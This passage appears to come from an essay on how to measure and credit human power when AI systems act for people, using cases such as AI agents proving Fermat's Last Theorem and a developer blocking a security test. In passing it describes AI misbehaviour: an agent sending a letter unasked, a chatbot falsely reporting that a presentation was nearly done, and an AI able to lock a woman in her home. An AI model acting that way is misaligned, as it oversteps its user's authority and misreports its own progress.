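| Can ring for taxis, but the AI controls the lock on her front door | 2.08 bits | 1.83 bits | 0 bits |

(Without the AI, the first and third women reach any destination with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.1. If the AI is hostile, the first still succeeds with probability 0.4 and the others never do.)

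Heitzig and Potham's formula, applied to an AI that is in fact helpful, gives all three women the same score. A nurse planning for next week would want this score, provided the AI is reliable. The second column shows how much each woman depends on the AI, and it distinguishes the second woman from the other two. This column should reflect the town as it would be on the day the AI stopped working. If the taxi firms have closed because everyone uses the AI, the first woman is no better off than the second.

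The third column is closest to Weber, who required power to hold up against resistance, and to Lovett and Pettit, who want protection in every scenario, however improbable. It picks out both the second woman and the third. The AI can shut the third woman in even though she hardly needs it, so a judge who looked only at dependence would wrongly think she was safe.

The 2025 version of the formula did include a hostile AI, but only in the person's expectations. It assumed that she would decide what to do by expecting the AI to take the worst action it hadn't committed itself to avoiding. It then calculated her power from what the AI would really do. Suppose an AI has two unlabelled buttons for two tasks. The person has no reason to prefer either button, so she presses one at random and gets the task she wants half the time, which gives her −1 bit of power. If the AI commits itself to a label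 for each button, a perfectly rational person always gets the task she wants, and her power rises to 1 bit. This gives the AI a reason to make commitments, and a binding commitment is also the kind of protection that Pettit looks for. But the formula rewards commitments for making the AI easier to use, so an AI whose lock she already understood would gain nothing by promising never to shut her in.

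The hostile figure depends on what the AI can do, so raising it requires limiting the AI or giving the person something the AI can't take away. A mechanical key on the inside of the third woman's front door would leave her first two figures unchanged and raise the last from 0 to 0.71.

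## Crediting people with what AI systems do for them

Someone judging whether a woman can get to the hospital has to ask whether her car starts if she drives herself, and whether her neighbour would come if she relies on him to drive her. An AI system that gets her there could resemble either the car or the neighbour, and the judge must decide which before choosing the tests.

### Tool or helper

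If the system is a tool, the judge can treat it as part of the woman's equipment and ask only whether she can use it and whether it works often enough. She doesn't need power over it, its help isn't a favour to her, and it deserves no more credit than a car would. If the system is a helper, it could fail to comply even when nothing is broken. The judge then has to find out what its compliance depends on, who adjusts when the plan goes wrong, and whether the system influences what she wants. The judge doesn't need to decide whether AI systems have desires, because compliance doesn't require any particular motive.

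People could call the same software an "advisor" or a "tool", so what they call it doesn't settle whether to credit them with what it does. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Angela, an American with several jobs and little support, who called her chatbot her "personal trainer", her "nutritionist" and her "advisor". In a survey reported in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (He, Houde and Weisz, 2025), one office worker would give no credit to AI "used as a dumb tool", for example to correct spelling, but would give it more credit the more it shaped the sentences.

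The office worker's approach resembles that of the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), which deals with the copyright status of works that people make with generative AI. The report distinguishes AI that assists an author from AI that stands in for human creativity, and holds that the difference depends on how someone uses the system, not on its inherent characteristics.

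The same approach works for power, but here the test is whether the failures that matter would disappear if the system became more capable. A better tool would have succeeded where a tool fails, but greater skill may not help when a helper refuses or misunderstands, because the helper could already do the job. For example, a neighbour who won't drive at night would be no more useful if he drove better. If the failures would disappear, as with a spelling checker that misses a word, the system is a tool for that purpose. If some would remain, the judge should treat it as a helper.

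By this test, even a simple machine can be a helper in one respect. Some printers reject other manufacturers' ink even though they are able to print with it. The owner of such a printer needs the manufacturer's cooperation to use cheap ink, but not to print in the ordinary way. The classification therefore depends on the kind of request, and the same AI system can be a tool when someone asks it to correct a letter and a helper when someone asks it to decide what the letter should say.

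### A proof in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, AI agents wrote out a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic, the company whose Claude models did the work, reports that dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines of code in 11 days. Tianyi Peng, the researcher who directed them, gave occasional instructions such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, humans wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, which stated the goal.

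The agents were helpers by the test above. They had to choose what to prove next and how to prove it, and even a more capable team could have spent its time on the wrong part.

The agents produced almost 14 lines a second, day and night, so nobody could have written this proof by hand in the same time. Whether Peng could prove the theorem himself, with a shorter proof written over several years, depends on his own skill. The run is no evidence either way, just as a lift from the neighbour doesn't show whether the woman can drive.

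He could get it proved, though, and the evidence for this goes beyond a single success. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after a switch to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and his collaborators had designed. It keeps a shared map of what remains to be proved. Mayr and Vetter look for this kind of adjustment after a failure in someone with an ability, as when the woman rings for a taxi because the neighbour's car won't start. The agents handled most of the smaller corrections. They usually checked that a statement was true before working on it, and on the third day one of them dropped its planned route after another pointed out a mistake.

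A later experiment makes it less likely that the original proof was a fluke. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that 1,000 agents running an early version of a newer model reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, without Prove2Me or a researcher to steer them. Their proof was one-seventh as long as the original.

Peng's steering may still have contributed in August, because the second team had a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. The software also sent the lead agent 19 reminders of the time left, each encouraging it to keep going. The experiment shows that a team with this much preparation needs nobody to direct it along the way, but people still had to choose the theorem and prepare the materials.

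If the power belongs to the people who choose the theorem, their choice must affect the result, and it seems to. Anthropic researchers also picked Vinogradov's theorem on sums of three primes, and agents running on three personal subscriptions formalised it through Prove2Me in three days. So what the agents prove varies with what the researchers want, at least within known mathematics.

Peng's power over Fermat's Last Theorem was nevertheless local, in Whittle's sense. The August run used an internal research model to generate about six billion tokens (words or parts of words), and few people outside the company could have obtained either the model or that much output. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a project to formalise a more modern proof, had £1 million to spend over five years. In his blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), he wonders whether Anthropic spent more.

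Buzzard compiled Anthropic's code and confirmed that the proof checks out. But he notes that the code provides neither of the things he had promised his funders, which were additions to Lean's mathematics library and a document that would let people explore the modern proof. He adds that mathematicians learn essentially nothing new about the theorem from the code, because it follows the early literature. A judge should therefore credit Peng with the power to get the theorem checked, but leave open whether he could have got it explained.

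The share of credit Peng should get depends on whom the judge counts. If he and the agents are the only necessary parties, the Shapley value gives him half. But DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory behind Prove2Me, names three other people who built the platform with him, and the proof also relied on Lean's library. Counting those three as one party and the people who wrote the library as another reduces his share to a quarter. The agents also adapted 106 files from two earlier projects, one of them Buzzard's, and followed an argument by Wiles. On any of these counts, it is true that Peng brought the proof about, as long as this isn't taken to mean that he did it alone.

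### Groceries and a letter that nobody asked for

Suppose the woman connects a personal agent to her bank account and her email. One morning, without being asked, it orders her groceries and writes to her sister to accept an invitation to lunch. She is pleased about both.

The shopper's pleasure with her groceries is enough to pass Abizadeh's welcome test after the event, but it doesn't show that the order depends on what she wants. Suppose she had decided to give up meat. If the agent would have noticed the recipes she was saving and left out the bacon, the order does depend on what she wants, and she has power over it even though she never gave an instruction. If the agent sends everybody on her street the same basket, she was lucky to get what she wanted. The weekly record may look the same for both agents. She might keep 18 of 20 items either way, because the standard basket suits people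 like her.

She did connect the agent on purpose. If she did so to avoid running out of food, then the groceries came about through her intentional action and she effected their arrival, even if the agent chose the day. The letter is less clearly her doing, because she may have wanted help with her correspondence without supposing that the agent would accept invitations.

She also has virtual control over the groceries, in Pettit's sense, as long as she checks her orders, because she can cancel one until the van leaves. She can't withdraw a letter that her sister has already read. An agent that showed her each draft and waited an hour would give her the same control over her letters, as long as she looked at them. (If the agent has also been working on her tastes, the objection from shaped wants applies to groceries and letters alike.)

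Some users have already regretted messages that an AI system wrote for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated analysis to rate 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for their potential to lead users to distorted beliefs, value judgements that weren't their own, or actions at odds with their values. Severe potential was most common for distorted beliefs, where it appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. The rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

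In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner and appeared to send the answers word for word. The assistant supplied emojis and instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours". Some users who sent AI-drafted messages later wrote things like "it wasn't me". Unlike the woman with the letter, they had asked for the drafts and could have read them before sending. When an agent sends a letter unasked, the user has no chance to read it first and notice a problem.

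In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. A judge who applied the welcome test as soon as a message was sent would therefore pass some of the messages that people later regretted.

Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by outcomes rather than capacities, and they don't claim to measure power-to. By their definition, a prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his own values can count as empowered, though he can't leave. Conversely, a user who sends a message he regrets may have been fully able to send a better one. Their figures help someone judging the woman's agent in a narrower way, by suggesting how often people let an AI system act or decide for them in ways they might not endorse. The ratings mostly concern potential disempowerment, because a conversation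 rarely shows what the user did next.

### A request that the developer has blocked

A technician at the hospital asks an AI system to check the booking system for security holes. The AI system declines because its developer has blocked such requests.

This case is realistic because Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners. Fable 5 has additional safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 has the relevant ones lifted. Suppose two equally skilled technicians make the request in the same words, but only one works for a trusted partner. Only that technician can get the test done, although the same model would do the work for both.

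The block could come from the model, which is like an unwilling neighbour if the developer trained it to decline, or from a separate filter that stops the request before the model deals with it, which is more like a locked gate. The technician can't get the help in either case. His power depends on the developer, who decides whether to block the request but isn't in the conversation. In Abizadeh's formula for social power, the developer is among those who assist a technician who has access and those who resist one who doesn't.

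The technician needs only the developer's permission, not power over the developer. If the developer can withdraw that permission at will, his power depends on its favour, as the subjects' power depended on the potentate's. Published criteria for withdrawing it and a fixed period of notice would make the developer more like the hired driver. Other companies' systems would also help, unless they all follow the same rule. In that case they would all fail him at once, like the neighbours on the darts team.

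A long record of compliance with one kind of request is weak evidence about another kind. Someone whose assistant has drafted a thousand emails without objection has learned very little about whether it would examine a computer network, just as forty lifts to the hospital don't show whether the neighbour would drive the woman to a casino. The judge has to look at requests of the relevant kind. Heitzig and Potham's measure handles this correctly because it counts a blocked goal as out of reach by that route.

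The block may still be a good idea. Patients have good reason to want the hospital's security holes to be harder for strangers to find, and the safeguard that stops strangers also stops the technician.

### The three cases side by side

| Question | Peng and the proof | The woman and her agent | The technician and the blocked test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool or helper? | Helper, because the agents chose the route | Helper, because the agent decides what to buy and write | Helper, because the model could do the work but doesn't |
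| Could the person do it alone? | Not at that size or speed | Yes, she can shop and write letters | Only if he has the skill himself |
| Can the person get it done through the AI? | Yes, with his employer's model and computers | Yes, if what it does would change with her wants | No, unless the developer gives him access |
| Is power over the helper necessary? | No | No | No, but the developer's permission is |
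| Is it luck or favour? | Not luck, but he depends on his employer | Luck, if the agent would have done the same whatever she wanted | Favour, if the developer can withdraw access at will |
| Does it happen without an order? | No, people set the goal | Yes, and she has more control over orders she can cancel than over letters | No, he has to ask |
| How should a judge divide the credit? | Among Peng, the agents and the people whose work they used; the shares depend on who counts | She gets credit for the arrangement, but little for the wording of the letter | Nothing to divide yet; with access, the developer is a third necessary party |

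The developer appears only in the last column because that is the only column where its decision changes the answer. Peng and the woman also depend on a developer that could impose new limits tomorrow. As long as it has no plans to, a judge can treat its cooperation as a background condition, like that of a willing neighbour.

### Feeling more capable

People who use AI systems every day often say they can do more than before. Between April and June 2025, Beacock and colleagues studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews, observation at home and at work, and follow-up interviews. Participants most often reported a stronger sense of being able to shape their lives. They felt this in practical tasks, clear thinking, emotions and relationships, and less often in dealings with large institutions.

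Some of these reports describe power that a judge would recognise. Liam, an American, photographed part of a broken door, learned the part's name from a chatbot and fixed the door. But the feeling of power also persisted when AI failed. Rhonda, a business owner, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it, and felt that AI had taken her from fulfilling 60 per cent of her potential to more than 80.

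Rhonda felt capable while she waited for the chatbot, but on that occasion she couldn't get a presentation through it. She *could* make one herself, and she did. She had overestimated what she could do through the chatbot and may have underestimated what she could do without it. People can also underestimate what they can do through an AI system. Someone who has never heard that a system can translate her medical letters may feel helpless, though a single request would be enough.

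The size of the feeling is also hard to interpret because participants with unpredictable lives and little support tended to report the largest gains. They may have gained the most, or they may have noticed each gain more because they had less to begin with. Beacock and colleagues warn that a psychological boost may not bring material effects or lasting capacity. They also recruited only people who already used AI daily, which excluded those who had tried it and given up in disappointment and would have lowered the average.

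Felt agency can still add to power. A woman who can't bring herself to knock on her neighbour's door lacks an ability that confidence would give her. One participant, a musician called Sheilagh, said her chatbot reminded her of all her good qualities. If that encouragement gets her to apply for a concert she would otherwise have passed up, it has increased what she can do. The judge should count the concert she can now get rather than the feeling, because the encouragement would feel just as good if no venue would ever book her.

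### Credit from other people

Onlookers' judgements might seem a better guide, since they don't depend on the user's mood. In their survey, He and colleagues asked 155 employees of a large technology company to imagine writing something at work with a partner, which was an AI system for 77 of them and a colleague for the other 78. Respondents rated who deserved authorship on a scale from −3 (the respondent alone) to +3 (the partner alone).

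| What the partner did | AI partner | Human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 |
| Wrote an equal share of the text | −0.67 | −0.16 |
| Wrote the complete text when asked | 1.85 | 2.47 |
| Wrote the complete text without being asked | 2.48 | 2.04 |

In the first three rows, the AI received significantly less credit than a colleague for the same work. The difference in the last row could easily be chance. But respondents gave an AI significantly more credit for a complete text it wrote unasked than for one they had requested. One respondent explained that "without my drive in the process" the AI would not have written the article.

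These ratings are a poor measure of power because they change when power doesn't. Suppose a person could get the same report, equally reliably, by asking either a colleague or an AI. Her power to get the report is the same either way, but she would keep more of the authorship if she used the AI. Respondents' reasons for such a difference included that a person takes responsibility for publishing the text and that machines don't get paid. These are sensible reasons for deciding whose name goes on a report, but they have no bearing on whether she could get one written.

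The effect of asking is a partial exception. Asking for a text is evidence that the person brought it about, so it is reasonable to credit her more for a requested text than for one that simply appeared. It doesn't follow that she has less power with an agent that writes unasked. If its reports would change with her wants, she may be able to get everything she could before, with less effort. (The respondents were also judging imaginary cases. Few people in 2025 had seen an AI produce a whole document without a request, and one respondent thought it impossible.)

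Brookings describes research in which merely labelling work as AI-generated changed how significant people found a task and how much they wanted to contribute to it. Such a label can't change what people were already able to do before it was applied.

A detailed record of who did what would correct some of these judgements. People can't always supply one from memory. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) reports that users misremember what they created with AI and what they created without it. *I Didn’t Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) offers a method that breaks a user's goal into specific requirements and traces how the user and the AI each influenced them, and applies it to 638 records of real collaborations. According to the summary of these findings in *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), AI may have little influence on the overall direction of a piece of work but more on small decisions that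 users don't always notice.

Such a record would help assign credit for the woman's letter, where she chose to see more of her sister and the agent chose Sunday lunch. But *When No One Owns the Judgment* argues that a record of contributions can't determine whether someone should lose professional credit, or who is responsible for harm, because those questions depend on the norms of the setting. Such a record can't settle questions of power either, because it doesn't show what the agent would have written if the woman had wanted to stay at home.

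### Getting a picture and being its author

Copyright law offers a useful contrast because authorship depends on who made the creative choices in a work, and someone can get exactly the picture she wants without having made them. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in 2025 that, with the technology then available, prompts alone don't give users enough control over an AI system's output to count as authors. As an illustration, it prompted a system for a cat in spectacles and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, with detailed wood. The resulting image showed a cat smoking a pipe, but it lacked the wood and included an unrequested human hand holding the newspaper.

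The Office relied partly on cases about human helpers. In one, an organisation commissioned a sculpture and gave the sculptor detailed suggestions. A court held that the suggestions were not enough to make the organisation a joint author. In another, a man who told a printer exactly how to rescale and print a set of maps counted as the author, because the printer only carried out his design. Both customers had the power to get the object made, but only the man with the maps had decided how it would look.

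The difference is clearer when someone makes repeated attempts. In Allen v. Perlmutter, the plaintiff wants to register an image he generated with more than 600 prompts (Mayer Brown, 2026). According to the government's brief, he chose his favourite from an array of results and then modestly revised it with other software (U.S. Copyright Office, 2026). The case was still pending on 28 May 2026 (Faegre Drinker, *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?*, 2026).

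The Office compares revising a prompt to rolling the dice again, because the system still determines how the instructions are carried out each time. Yet a person who can keep trying may have a lot of power to get a picture she likes. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 200 chance of producing one, she has about a 95% chance of getting at least one in 600 attempts. She decides what counts as success and when to stop, even though she doesn't control the result of any single attempt.

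British law comes closer to rewarding this kind of power. As He and colleagues explain, it gives ownership of a computer-generated work to whoever made the "arrangements necessary" for its creation. Someone who typed 600 prompts to get an image would probably have a stronger claim to it in Britain than in the United States, though her power to obtain it would be the same in both countries.
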